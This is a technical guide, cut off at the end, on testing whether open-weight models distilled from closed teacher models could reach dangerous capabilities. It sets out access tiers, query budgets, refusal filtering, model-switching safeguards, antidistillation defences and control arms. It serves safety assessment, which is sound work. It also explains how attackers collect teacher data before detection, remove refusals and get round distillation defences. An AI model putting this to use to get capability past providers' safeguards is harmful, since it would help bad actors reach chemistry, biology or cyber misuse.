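The two arms are most informative together. If the model crosses the threshold at tier 1, paying customers of a closed provider could probably reproduce the result, and the developer has a strong reason not to release the model. If the model stays below the threshold at every tier, a safeguard failure at the teacher's provider shouldn't change the verdict. A model that stays below the threshold at tier 1 but crosses it at tier 3 is the difficult case, because its safety depends on safeguards that another company runs and can change at any time.

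### Would an attacker with an unrestricted teacher need a student?

A Tier 3 attacker can get a strong model to answer any question, so they could ask the teacher for help directly. Because the teacher is more capable than the student, the student would add nothing, and the arm would measure a danger that exists with or without the open-weight release.

This objection assumes that attackers keep their access. The criminal with the stolen API key had it for about three weeks. By the time the researchers published in August, about a month after their tests, providers had blocked their ways of recovering hidden reasoning. If an attacker used a few weeks of access to build a training set, no provider could shut down the student model trained on it.

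How useful a student model is to an attacker depends on the task. Someone who needs a single answer can ask the closed model once and save the answer. A student is more useful when new questions keep coming up, as they would in a long laboratory project whenever something went wrong. Anthropic describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malicious software whenever security products detected it. That work needs a model that is available every day, and Anthropic could interrupt it by closing accounts. Nobody could have interrupted it that way if the group had been running its own student.

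So the objection holds for brief, one-off misuse and for an attacker who has stolen the teacher's weights. It fails when an attacker needs help for longer than their access to the teacher lasts.

Another reason to run tier 3, even if no attacker has an unrestricted teacher, is that it can approximate a clever attacker, just as the helpful-only o3 stood in for a jailbroken o3 in the gpt-oss study. The assessor's staff have a few weeks to think of harmless questions that draw out useful answers, while outside attackers have as long as the model remains worth training. A helpful-only teacher makes up for some of that difference.

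### What official guidance asks for

Under the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, developers should elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the misusers in each risk scenario realistically could. Evaluators should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only version. In the US, under the second draft of guidance on misuse of foundation models that the standards agency NIST published in January 2025, developers likewise start from profiles of likely attackers and then work out what those attackers could do.

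Company policies use similar language. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI aims to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract, by testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. Before Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, the policy required testers to have enough resources to extrapolate to what realistic attackers could do, and to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible.

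These passages are about eliciting the full capabilities of the model under test, and they don't settle how much access an assessor should have to a second model used as its teacher. Still, most attackers could realistically and easily buy answers from a public product, so it seems fair to read the EU wording as calling for a tier 1 distillation arm for any open-weight model the chapter covers. The chapter covers only models with systemic risk, which leaves out many smaller ones. Tier 3 goes beyond the minimum unless the risk scenario includes an attacker with exceptional access.

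A matching requirement therefore depends heavily on which attackers the developer includes in its scenarios. The developer could technically meet it by assuming an attacker as unskilled as the one in Meta's Code World Model assessment. A fixed set of access tiers makes that harder because the developer has to report which tiers it tested.

Anthropic's older policy also called for an informal forecast of how much the results might improve with further training and elicitation before the next full round of tests. A developer can restrict a closed model after that next round, but it comes too late to change an open-weight release, so the forecast for open weights has to cover a longer period.

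### Teachers that don't exist yet

The forecast only needs to cover the period when the student is among the best models an attacker can run privately, because after that it isn't worth training. If the developer expects much better open-weight models within a year, teachers released in two years matter less, because attackers will have better students to train by then.

Few small groups have the hardware to run a model as large as Muse Spark 1.2, so a 30-billion-parameter student could remain attractive to most of them long after larger open models had overtaken it. A developer of small models should therefore look further ahead, or at least compare its model with others that run on the same hardware.

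The assessor can make the forecast by repeating the arm with successive generations of teacher, keeping the student, the prompts, the number of answers and the training the same. The assessor can then measure how quickly the student's score has risen as teachers have improved, and extend the trend.

The chemistry experiment shows how inaccurate an extrapolation from only two results can be. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and the model people call Claude 3.6 Sonnet four months later. The average PGR was 38.8% with the first as teacher and 47.2% with the second, a rise of 2.1 percentage points a month. A straight line through those results would have predicted a PGR of about 62% for Claude 4 Opus, which came out seven months later, but the actual figure was 71.1%.

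Opus was also Anthropic's larger and more expensive class of model, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of time. An assessor can avoid that problem by comparing only the best model of each generation. It also helps to plot the student's score against the teacher's score on the same test instead of against the date. The assessor can then make a separate forecast, usually from more data, of how good teachers will be in a year.

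At tier 1, the trend may not be upward. Fable was more capable than Opus 4.6, but its cyber safeguards made it a worse source for Zhipu. A new generation of teachers can be better at the subject but refuse more requests about it, and a student's score reflects both changes. Tier 3 results are easier to extrapolate because refusals don't affect them, and the assessor can judge separately how well future safeguards will work.

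A frontier laboratory can also use an unreleased model as a stand-in for next year's public one, and so measure part of what it would otherwise have to forecast. Anthropic, for example, had Mythos 5 while the general public could use only weaker models. The gpt-oss cyber trial used an unreleased teacher, but that teacher was a precursor of o3, which was already on sale, so the trial could not show what a later teacher would add.

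The laboratory should run the stand-in twice, once with the safeguards it plans to ship, to estimate what a future customer could get, and once at tier 3. Results from a stand-in apply only up to its own release date, and a rival may release a better model before then. A developer that releases only open models would need a public institute with early access to closed models to do this part of the test.

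The two methods can also be combined. Suppose a student scores 34 with the best public teacher and 41 with a model that will go on sale in six months, both at tier 1, and the danger threshold is 45. If scores keep rising at the same rate, the student will reach the threshold a little over nine months after release. The developer has to judge whether attackers will have switched to a better open-weight model by then.

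## How many queries should the test allow?

The assessor should train the student on several amounts of teacher data, each three to ten times as large as the last, up to the most that a specified attacker could collect. Money rarely limits an attacker who only wants written answers. About $500 now buys as many tokens from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as Kaunismaa and colleagues used in their main chemistry dataset. The supply of good prompts and the risk of detection usually limit the attacker more.

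### Requests, tokens, money and time

Providers can count and limit requests, so a test budget measured in requests is easy to compare with a known distillation campaign. But a request doesn't always produce a training example. When Kaunismaa and colleagues used the classifier-guarded system, they generated about 13,500 questions and ended up with 4,035 usable answers. At that rate, 5,000 requests would yield about 1,500 examples.

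Tokens measure how much text the student trains on. The chemistry answers averaged just under 2,000 tokens each. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes a 35-billion-parameter model for office work, reports training on agent records that averaged 26,900 tokens each. A million tokens would cover about 500 of the chemistry answers or 37 of the agent records.

Money is the best unit for comparing attackers, and it includes the cost of failed attempts. But prices change, and OpenAI charges half as much for output from GPT-6 Sol as from the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A dollar budget should allow for queries becoming cheaper after the open-weight model's release.

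Time before detection matters because a provider can close an attacker's accounts. The number of answers an attacker can collect is roughly

accounts × answers per account per day × days before detection

The attempt to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning in July 2026 lasted about three weeks. That is only one detected campaign, so its length isn't a reliable estimate of the average.

The assessor should set the budget as a number of examples kept for training, and report the requests, tokens and money needed to reach each number. Others can then work out how many days a particular attacker would need to collect the examples.

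### Why agent records cost more

A written answer takes one request. An agent makes a new request at every turn, and each request includes the whole record so far, so the attacker pays for the early steps again and again. If a record of *L* tokens has *n* turns of equal length, the total input is about

*L*(*n* − 1)/2

A 27,000-token record with 50 turns therefore needs about 660,000 tokens of input. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The input would cost about $6.60, and the output would cost about $0.70 if the teacher wrote half of the record. A typical chemistry answer would cost about $0.10.

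Providers charge less for input text they have recently processed. OpenAI charges $1 per million tokens for it on GPT-6 Astra, which would reduce the cost of the example agent record from about $7.30 to $1.60. That is still about 16 times the cost of the chemistry answer. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million on Claude Fable 5.2, a fortieth of the normal input price.

Agents also fail more often on long tasks, and the attacker pays for the failures too. *RepoEviAgent* (2026) collects four attempts at each software task, with up to 250 turns per attempt, and keeps only those that meet every essential criterion. If one attempt in four succeeded, each usable record in the example would cost $6.40, and 10,000 of them would cost $64,000, compared with $970 for 10,000 chemistry answers.

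### What written answers cost

The main chemistry dataset had 9.7 million tokens. The table shows what that much output would cost at OpenAI's listed prices, excluding the much smaller cost of the prompts.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | One attempt per prompt | Ten attempts per prompt | Output tokens for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $10 | $97 | $970 | 100 billion |
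| GPT-5.6 Sol | $20 | $194 | $1,940 | 50 billion |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $485 | $4,850 | 20 billion |

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol, so an assessor should look up the price of the exact model it plans to use. The real cost will be higher if the provider charges for hidden reasoning. Anthropic has offered a 50% discount on large batches of requests that can wait, but this suits written answers better than agent records because an agent needs the result of each step before it can take the next.

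An attacker with a million dollars could buy about ten million chemistry answers from GPT-6 Astra. The largest OpenThoughts dataset, an open collection for training reasoning models, has 1.2 million examples.

### How scores grow with more examples

In 2025, two well-known results gave very different impressions of how much data distillation needs. The s1 project trained a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen reasoning traces and made it much better at mathematics. DeepSeek trained its R1 distilled models on 800,000 examples.

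*NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using Llama 3.1 8B as the student. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the model scored 29.0% before further training and 36.9% after training on the s1 data, while DeepSeek's distilled version scored 46.3%. On a mathematics test, the scores were 49.1%, 59.4% and 89.1%. The thousand s1 examples therefore produced almost half of DeepSeek's gain in science, but only about a quarter of its gain in mathematics.

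They also trained the student on random samples of their own dataset, which contained full reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1.

| Training examples | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.0% | 49.1% |
| 1,000 | 37.1% | 57.8% |
| 10,000 | 37.6% | 61.3% |
| 100,000 | 42.5% | 67.5% |
| 500,000 | 48.3% | 72.3% |

An assessor who looked only at the science scores and stopped at 10,000 examples would have seen a plateau and missed a further gain of almost 11 points. The plateau may be partly due to the training set-up, because the student went through the 1,000 examples ten times but the 10,000 examples only six times. With a 70-billion-parameter student, the science score rose from 63.5% to 67.6%, or about two points for each tenfold increase in examples.

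*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) tested training sets of 316 to 31,600 examples. Scores generally rose with size, but the trend was clearer in mathematics and code than in science. The team then built a set of 1.2 million examples, partly by collecting 16 answers to each question. Li and colleagues compared models trained on 100,000 and 1.2 million OpenThoughts examples. With the larger set, the mathematics score rose from 88.1% to 91.2%, but the score on MMLU-Pro, which covers a wide range of academic subjects, fell from 62.8% to 59.1%. The drop isn't very surprising, because only about a twelfth of the OpenThoughts examples are science.

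Agents show a similar mix of steady growth and plateaus. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the share of software problems an agent solved rose from 6.2% with no training examples to 57.8% with 60,000, and the gains began to level off beyond 48,000. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenThoughts-Agent* that prompts can cause a plateau. Scores barely changed when they increased their data from 31,600 to 100,000 records by having the teacher repeat the same tasks. When they also reworded some of the tasks, scores on two benchmarks rose by 7.7 and 5.0 points over the same range. They changed how often each task appeared too, so the rewording may not explain the whole gain.

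Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, where a computer can often check the answer and one general method can solve many problems. In a field that depends more on specific facts, a student could need more examples or stop improving once the prompts no longer cover anything new. The chemistry experiment is the closest direct evidence, but it stopped at 10,000 examples, while performance on some tasks was still rising.

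Access matters too. The teachers in the OpenThoughts and NaturalThoughts studies were open models that showed their full reasoning, which corresponds to tier 2. When Li and colleagues trained a student on final answers alone, it scored a few points lower and couldn't use extra thinking time well. An assessor with tier 1 access shouldn't assume its curve will look like those from OpenThoughts and NaturalThoughts.

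### Which limit comes first

For written answers, attackers are likely to run out of good prompts before they run out of money. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 ways of producing tasks, using 10,000 records from each. Scores on one software benchmark ranged from zero to 32% depending on the method, so choosing the right tasks mattered far more than buying a few thousand extra records.

Some of those prompts need an expert, but not all of them do. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has. Kaunismaa and colleagues, however, took a list of harmless chemicals from a public database and had the closed model write a question about each one. The scarce skill is knowing which subjects to ask about and recognising a bad answer, and a group with one competent specialist may have enough of it.

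Detection becomes the main limit for an attacker who wants hundreds of thousands of answers or more. Training the student is a smaller obstacle. Raoof and colleagues needed 160 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 agent records, which would cost $480 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Training a 70-billion-parameter student might cost around $4,200 if the cost grows in proportion to model size. In the earlier example, 10,000 agent records from GPT-6 Astra would cost at least $16,000, so the attacker would spend more on the teacher's answers than on training. RL takes more computing. The team's main RL run, also on an 8-billion-parameter model, used about 1,100 GPU-hours on an older chip.

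Money is therefore the limiting factor mainly for small groups that want many agent records. They might do better with a cheaper teacher. Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers and found that GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest on the benchmarks but produced the weakest student.

### Drawing the curve

For written answers, an assessor can use sets of about 1,000, 3,200, 10,000, 32,000 and 100,000 examples, with each set about √10 (3.16) times the size of the one before. Guha and colleagues used the same spacing. For agent records, a range from 300 to 10,000 would be more affordable.

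If each training set is *r* times as large as the last, all the smaller training runs together cost at most 1/(*r* − 1) times as much as the largest one, which is 46% for a factor of √10 and 11% for a factor of ten. The smaller sets can be random samples of the largest, as they were in the chemistry experiment, so they need no extra queries. But evaluation costs about the same at every size, and it could become the largest expense if experts have to grade the answers.

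Testing with random samples may slightly underestimate what an attacker with a small budget could achieve by choosing questions carefully. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a student model trained on 10,000 questions on which two models disagreed scored 39.7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 37.6% for a student trained on a random sample of the same size. The assessor could add a selected set at one of the smaller sizes to see how much selection matters.

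Every score needs an interval that accounts for the limited number of test questions and the differences between training runs. Raoof and colleagues report that scores from repeated runs of the same RL set-up varied by about two points. An assessor who trains only one student at each size can easily mistake that variation for an effect of the data.

### When to stop

The assessor should write down the stopping rule before training, because it is tempting to stop at a convenient score. It needs to fix the danger threshold, the attacker's largest budget and the smallest gain that would matter. If the student's score is *s*, the threshold is *T* and *k* steps remain before the attacker's budget runs out, the student has to gain an average of

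(*T* − *s*)/*k*

points per step to reach the threshold. The assessor can stop when any of these conditions is met:

- The whole interval around the score is above the threshold.
- On two steps in a row, the upper end of the interval for the gain is below the average gain needed.
- The student has trained on as much data as the named attacker could collect.

Two flat steps are a safer requirement than one, given how the science score in the NaturalThoughts experiment started rising again after 10,000 examples.

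Suppose that the student scores 37, the threshold is 45 and two steps remain, so the average gain needed is four points. If each score has a standard error of one point, the 95% interval for the difference between two scores extends about 2.8 points either way. If the measured gain is one point, the true gain could be as high as 3.8, which is just below four, so the result counts as flat. With a standard error of 1.5 points, even a measured gain of zero wouldn't count as flat, because the true gain could be as high as 4.2. The assessor would need more training runs or more test questions before stopping.

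### Reading the curve

These invented scores show three possible results for a model with a danger threshold of 45.

| Training examples | Plateau | Steady rise | Noisy curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 3,200 | 32 | 28 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 31 | 28 |
| 32,000 | 37 | 34 | 37 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 37 | 30 |

A plateau suggests that more data of the same kind won't help much, but the assessor still has to find out whether the cause is the student, the teacher, the prompts or a benchmark that is too easy. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B improved from 71.8% to 79.7% as the training set grew from 16,500 to 88,900 examples, but the last two increases in data added only 0.3 and 0.4 points. Another student also levelled off, and switching it to a different teacher added just 0.4 points, so the teacher probably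 wasn't the main limit. An assessor should also try a batch of new prompts before accepting a plateau.

If the student's score rises steadily, the assessor can estimate how much data it would need to reach the threshold. The student in the table gains three points per step and is eight points short at 100,000 examples. If that trend continued, it would need about 2.2 million answers, which would cost around $210,000 from GPT-6 Astra at 10 cents each. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, and the curve might flatten before the student reaches the threshold.

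A noisy curve of scores against training data doesn't support a trend in either direction. *AgentArk* (2026) reports such a curve for a student model with only 0.6 billion parameters, whose scores on school mathematics and medical questions often stalled or fell as the data grew. The assessor should train several students at each dataset size and retest the best one on new questions, rather than simply average the results, because an attacker can also train several and keep the best.

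### Naming the attacker

The student's score rises steadily in the table, so the test can reach opposite verdicts depending on how many queries it allows. A small group that can collect 10,000 answers gets a student that scores 31, well below the threshold. An attacker with $210,000 to spend on teacher queries might reach 45, but would need to send millions of requests, about as many as in some of the campaigns Anthropic detected.

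Before the test, the developer should describe the attacker, including how much they can spend on queries, how many accounts they have and how long they can use them. Describing the budget only as "large" or "realistic" would let the developer choose whichever point on the curve looks safest. The seven-figure budget in the gpt-oss study covered computing, so a similar attacker would need a separate budget for querying the teacher model.

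### Why not run only the largest budget?

A worst-case test might be simpler if it gave the student as much data as possible and skipped the smaller runs. If that student stays below the threshold, students that attackers train on less data should too.

That shortcut can fail because more data doesn't always help. The MMLU-Pro score fell when the OpenThoughts set grew from 100,000 to 1.2 million examples. Li and colleagues also found that their questions chosen for disagreement produced the same GPQA-Diamond score at 500,000 examples as at 100,000, while random questions kept improving the student. A very large dataset can contain more repetition and weaker prompts, so the largest run may not produce the most dangerous student.

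Skipping the smaller runs also saves less than a third of the training cost when runs are spaced by a factor of √10. And if the student crosses the threshold, the developer can't tell from a single result whether the attacker needed $500 or $500,000 worth of answers. If $500 worth is enough, far more people could make the model dangerous, and their requests would be much harder for a provider to notice.

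## Should refusals and other bad outputs be filtered from the training data?

Yes. An attacker would throw away refusals before training, so an assessor who keeps them will probably underestimate the risk. The assessor should also remove wrong answers wherever a check can identify them reliably. But filtering changes which topics the student learns about, because teachers refuse most often on questions close to the dangerous task. The assessor should therefore report how many answers remain on each topic.

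### What can be wrong with a teacher's answers

Teacher data can contain open refusals, vague or partial answers, answers from a weaker model than the assessor asked for, and plain mistakes.

Open refusals are the easiest bad outputs to find. On recent Claude models, separate classifiers can decline a request, and the API then returns a refusal marker, usually with a category such as cyber or biology, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Harmless work can trigger either category. A model may also decline in ordinary prose, which a script has to recognise from the wording. *SafeSteer* (2026), a study of safety training, searched for stock refusal phrases and used another model as a judge to correct for the search's mistakes.

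A classifier can also interrupt an answer halfway, and Anthropic tells customers to discard the partial text. Vague answers are harder to find because nothing marks them, and a student trained on them may learn to leave out the details. Providers sometimes weaken answers on purpose. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with hidden limits that weakened its answers to some requests about developing frontier AI. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic and agreed to make them visible after researchers protested. The launch document, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes the measures for cyber, biology and distillation as visible from the start. An assessor working in those fields therefore has no particular reason to suspect hidden weakening by Anthropic, but can't rule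 it out for every provider.

Sometimes a weaker model answers a blocked request. In Claude's apps, a blocked Fable request goes automatically to Opus 5 for biology and chemistry, or to Opus 4.8 for offensive cyber techniques. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. API customers have to turn this fallback on, and each response names the model that wrote it. OpenAI has used a similar system in Codex, its coding agent. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) describes flagged requests going to the less capable GPT-5.2, with a notice to the user and the model's name in the response log. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI offers an optional retry with a weaker model and promises that this control won't switch models silently.

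Both companies document ways of telling users about a switch, but an assessor whose script saves only the text of each answer will miss it. Even a script that looks for Anthropic's switch marker can miss some switched answers, because the API may send later turns of the same conversation to the weaker model for about an hour without a new marker. The assessor should save the model name with every answer.

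A dataset labelled "Fable" could contain Opus 5's answers on the topics that matter most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes Opus 5 as less capable in biology than Fable 5. The assessor can keep Opus 5's answers, since an attacker might prefer them to nothing, but should report what share of the dataset they make up and not attribute the result to Fable alone.

Long agent records are especially likely to contain output from more than one model, because Anthropic's classifiers also check the files and search results that the model reads. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of triggering a switch to another model, about 40% of 50-turn records would contain at least one switch.

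SFT trains the student on wrong answers exactly as it does on right ones, so the student learns both. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) found that adding model-written examples helped students somewhat, but that the noisy examples diluted the better training data.

### Do students copy refusals?

A student trained on a dataset full of refusals should learn to refuse. There is less agreement about whether it also picks up the teacher's reluctance from outputs that aren't refusals.

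*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers that refused whenever a hidden trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' written answers picked up this habit weakly or not at all. It could transfer much more strongly to students trained on the teachers' probabilities for each word, which outsiders rarely get. According to the paper, if the sampled answers don't contain the triggered refusals, the student has little to learn them from. This suggests that deleting refusals from written data prevents most of the transfer.

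In *SafeSteer*, the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but its students didn't become unusually reluctant to answer. However, the students were trained with on-policy distillation instead of SFT, and the researchers designed the method to keep its effects narrow. The result therefore provides little evidence about SFT on a dataset with thousands of refusals.

Removing every refusal may not be enough to stop the student refusing. In *Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained students on a harm-avoiding teacher's correct answers to science and technology questions, with no harmful requests or refusals in the data, and concluded that distillation can shift a student's behaviour. However, Yu and colleagues found that a Chinese teacher model's political censorship didn't pass to students trained on finance. Because the evidence is mixed, the assessor should measure how often the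 student refuses after training.

Skipping that step can reverse the result of a test. Suppose a student attempts every task before distillation and solves 35% of them. After distillation it refuses 40% of the tasks and solves half of the rest, so its score is 0.6 × 50% = 30%. The training seems to have made the student less capable, although it does much better on the tasks it attempts. The 50% isn't a reliable estimate of its ability either, because those tasks may be easier than the ones it refused. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, which documents the evaluation software Inspect, warns that a refusal typically scores zero and looks the same as a real failure. Inspect can be set to report an error instead, which makes refusals easy to count.

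### Choosing a filter

Keeping every output simulates a careless attacker, though it is the simplest policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls filtering the teacher's responses crucial to getting the best performance from distillation. Anyone competent enough to train a model would probably know this, so a test that uses unfiltered data can't represent the worst case.

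Dropping refusals has almost no downside and should be the minimum. Dropping wrong answers too gives the student better examples, but it tends to remove the hardest problems, as it did in the gpt-oss trial, which kept only successful solutions. The assessor can recover some of these problems by asking the teacher each question several times. In *Imprinting*, each teacher gave four answers to some of the questions, and the researchers kept the first correct one. If a teacher solves a hard problem 20% of the time, four independent attempts have a 59% chance of producing at least one correct solution.

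An assessor can also train the student on everything, including refusals, and apply anti-refusal training afterwards. The later training can get the student to answer again, and in the gpt-oss study such training did little harm to general ability. But it can't supply the information missing from the teacher's refusals. If 3,000 of 10,000 answers are refusals, the student has only 7,000 answers to learn the subject from.

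The best choice for the main arm is therefore to drop refusals and identifiable mistakes, train the student, and then apply anti-refusal training if the student still declines evaluation tasks. The assessor should keep the raw data so a later reviewer can apply a different filter without querying the teacher again.

### Refused questions are not a random sample

Filtering out refusals leaves only the requests the teacher answered, which biases the set of topics. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it sets its cyber classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

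Refusal rates can vary widely within one subject. For the classifier-guarded system in the chemistry experiment, Kaunismaa and colleagues cite a refusal rate of about 26% on a set of graduate-level chemistry questions, but the system refused nearly all of their own harmless questions, which were closer to the dangerous tasks.

Here is an invented example, in which an assessor sends a teacher 10,000 harmless questions about computing.

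| Topic | Questions | Refusal rate | Answers left | Share of questions | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General programming | 4,000 | 1% | 3,960 | 40% | 55% |
| Secure configuration | 3,000 | 10% | 2,700 | 30% | 37% |
| Analysis of known flaws | 3,000 | 80% | 600 | 30% | 8% |
| Total | 10,000 | 27% | 7,260 | 100% | 100% |

The overall refusal rate is 27%, but refusals are concentrated in the topic closest to cyber offence, which makes up 30% of the questions and only 8% of the answers. The 600 answers that remain on that topic probably come from its mildest questions. Asking more questions of the same kind would produce more answers but wouldn't correct that bias. Since the chemistry student model gained most from the subject closest to the test, losing these answers could lower the score considerably.

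Despite the bias, the filtered data is a fair basis for a tier 1 estimate, because a real customer of the same provider would face the same refusals. The result does not show the most the teacher could teach. To estimate that, the assessor can put the same questions to a helpful-only teacher at tier 3 and compare the two students.

The assessor should report the refusal rate and the number of answers left for each topic, along with the collection dates. The dates matter because providers adjust their classifiers, as Anthropic did with Fable's biology classifier in August 2026. The order of the questions can matter too. OpenAI may run extra checks on every request from an account that has recently sent many risky-looking ones, so a topic left until last could look more restricted than it is. Refusals can also use up the budget, because Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks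 before any output, though not for cyber requests blocked at that stage.

### Checking whether answers are right

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a short program can check whether the solver recovered the hidden text, so the assessor can test thousands of solutions cheaply. The program checks only the outcome, so a solution that passes may still include wasted steps or a lucky guess.

Responses to questions with a known answer are slightly harder to check. For part of its dataset, *Imprinting* used a judge model to decide whether each response agreed with a reference answer. The judge came from a different model family than the teachers and students, which reduces the chance that it favours answers in their style.

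Much of the work in practical biology can't be checked by running a program or comparing it with a single reference answer, so the assessor has to rely on an expert's or a model's judgment. Kaunismaa and colleagues' better grading method missed about half of the mistakes planted in chemistry answers. If 30% of a teacher's answers contained a serious mistake and a filter caught half of those without removing any good answers, about 18% of the remaining answers would still contain a serious mistake.

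Experts may filter the answers better, but few assessors could pay them to read 10,000. Experts can instead check a random sample to estimate the error rate and correct a smaller set in full. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* uses noisy examples as a warm-up and saves the high-quality data for the last stage of training. An assessor in biology could similarly train on the unchecked answers first and finish with the expert-corrected ones.

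A teacher that makes many mistakes isn't necessarily harmless, though, since Llama gained from a chemistry teacher that was well short of expert quality.

### Answers altered to resist distillation

A provider can also alter its outputs so that they remain correct and readable but make poor training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced a method that changes the teacher's choice of words in reasoning traces to make them less useful to a student, while trying to preserve the teacher's accuracy. In a talk with the same title, one of the researchers describes a case where student accuracy fell from 62% to about 45% while the teacher stayed at 80%. Most of the traces looked reasonable, apart from oddities such as computer codes in a school maths problem. A filter that checks only final answers would let many of these traces through.

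Early tests of such defences used students that trained on every trace equally. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also tested an adaptive student, which gave more weight to the traces that helped it most. On school maths problems, students scored about 57% after learning from an unaltered teacher. With altered traces, the ordinary student scored 34% and the adaptive one 52%. The defence therefore lowered the ordinary student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only five. It also lowered the teacher's own accuracy by five points.

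Later training can also undo the damage. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that after RL, students trained on lightly or moderately altered traces almost caught up with students trained on normal ones. Heavy alteration had a lasting effect, but it also ruined the teacher's answers. Even light alteration reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, which Javaheri and colleagues think is probably too much for a provider to accept.

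Some newer defences may be harder to defeat. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes altering the style of the traces, and a paraphrasing program failed to undo the effect. But attackers could adapt in other ways, and *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) shows that the same defence can seem effective or useless depending on the attacker's query budget and the API's features. Most of this research used small models and mathematics, so nobody can predict with much confidence how these defences would perform in biology or cyber.

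For a worst-case test, it is safer to assume that a provider's alterations to its outputs offer little lasting protection. A low score after plain SFT could mean only that the assessor trained less cleverly than an attacker would, so the assessor should include an adaptive student and, where success is easy to check, a stage of RL. If the provider is cooperating, the assessor should also ask whether it alters its outputs and request unaltered ones for tiers 2 and 3.

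### Overlap with the evaluations

Most of the faults above make the student look less capable than it could be, but training data that overlaps with the evaluation makes it look more capable. Suppose 10 of 100 test questions also appear in the training data, and the student gets nine of those right and 36 of the other 90. Its overall score is 45%, but its score on the new questions is only 40%. If the danger threshold were 45%, the student would reach it only because of the overlap.

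The assessor should search for reworded questions as well as exact copies. The search should also cover examples that share a specific answer, such as the same flaw in the same program or the same chemical, as in the chemistry experiment. Removing the whole surrounding subject would go too far, because it would take out the most relevant data, just as refusals do.

Text searches miss some kinds of overlap. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, teachers that had trained on a benchmark passed on behaviour linked to it even when the students saw only sequences of numbers. A teacher may therefore give its student some advantage on a public benchmark through data that looks unrelated. The safest remedy is to add private questions that neither the teacher nor the student could have seen, like the unpublished laboratory protocols in the gpt-oss study, and to report those scores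 separately.

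## Which controls are needed, and how should the result be read?

A full test has six arms. The most important comparison is between RL alone and distillation followed by RL, because it measures what a closed teacher adds for an attacker who already knows how to train models. The release decision depends on whether the best score could exceed a danger threshold, and on how a public reference model scores after the same training. An assessor who finds no gain has to show that the training and the benchmark could have revealed one.

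### The six arms

| Arm | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-refusal training alone | The version for release | Ability that refusals were hiding |
| SFT on the student's own outputs | Anti-refusal training alone | The effect of extra fine-tuning |
| SFT on public text | SFT on the student's own outputs | What freely available material adds |
| SFT on the closed teacher's outputs | SFT on own outputs and on public text | What the teacher's answers add |
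| RL alone | Anti-refusal training alone | What an attacker can reach with RL but no teacher |
| Distillation, then RL | RL alone | What the teacher adds for an attacker who also uses RL |

The last five arms should all start from the copy that has had anti-refusal training, so that none of them gains just by refusing less. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's accuracy on biology questions, its rate of compliance with dangerous requests, and the quality of its writing, before and after its refusals are removed. It multiplies accuracy by compliance to get "effective dangerous capability". A model that gets 70% of the questions right and complies with 10% of requests scores 7%. If its compliance rises to 95%, its score rises to 66.5%, although the model has learned nothing. Keeping the three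 measures separate in every arm prevents an assessor from mistaking higher compliance for learning.

In the arm that trains the student on its own outputs, the assessor should use the same prompts, amount of text and filter as in the teacher arm. Matched prompts would remove a doubt about the chemistry result of Kaunismaa and colleagues, whose students wrote their own questions as well as their own answers. If the assessor keeps only the student's correct answers, training on them is a simple form of RL, so this arm can produce a real gain. It's still a fair control, since an attacker without a teacher could do the same.

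For the public-text arm, the assessor can first have the student turn the text into questions and answers, so that the format doesn't put this arm at a disadvantage.

RL alone can be an unfairly weak control for agents. *ACLArena* (2026) applied RL to search tasks without any SFT beforehand, and the model then produced fewer correctly formatted outputs and more that were cut off. An assessor who compares distillation with such a control might credit the closed teacher with a gain that any correctly formatted examples would have produced. A short round of SFT on the student's own successful attempts before the RL would make the comparison fairer.

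### Why distillation should come before RL

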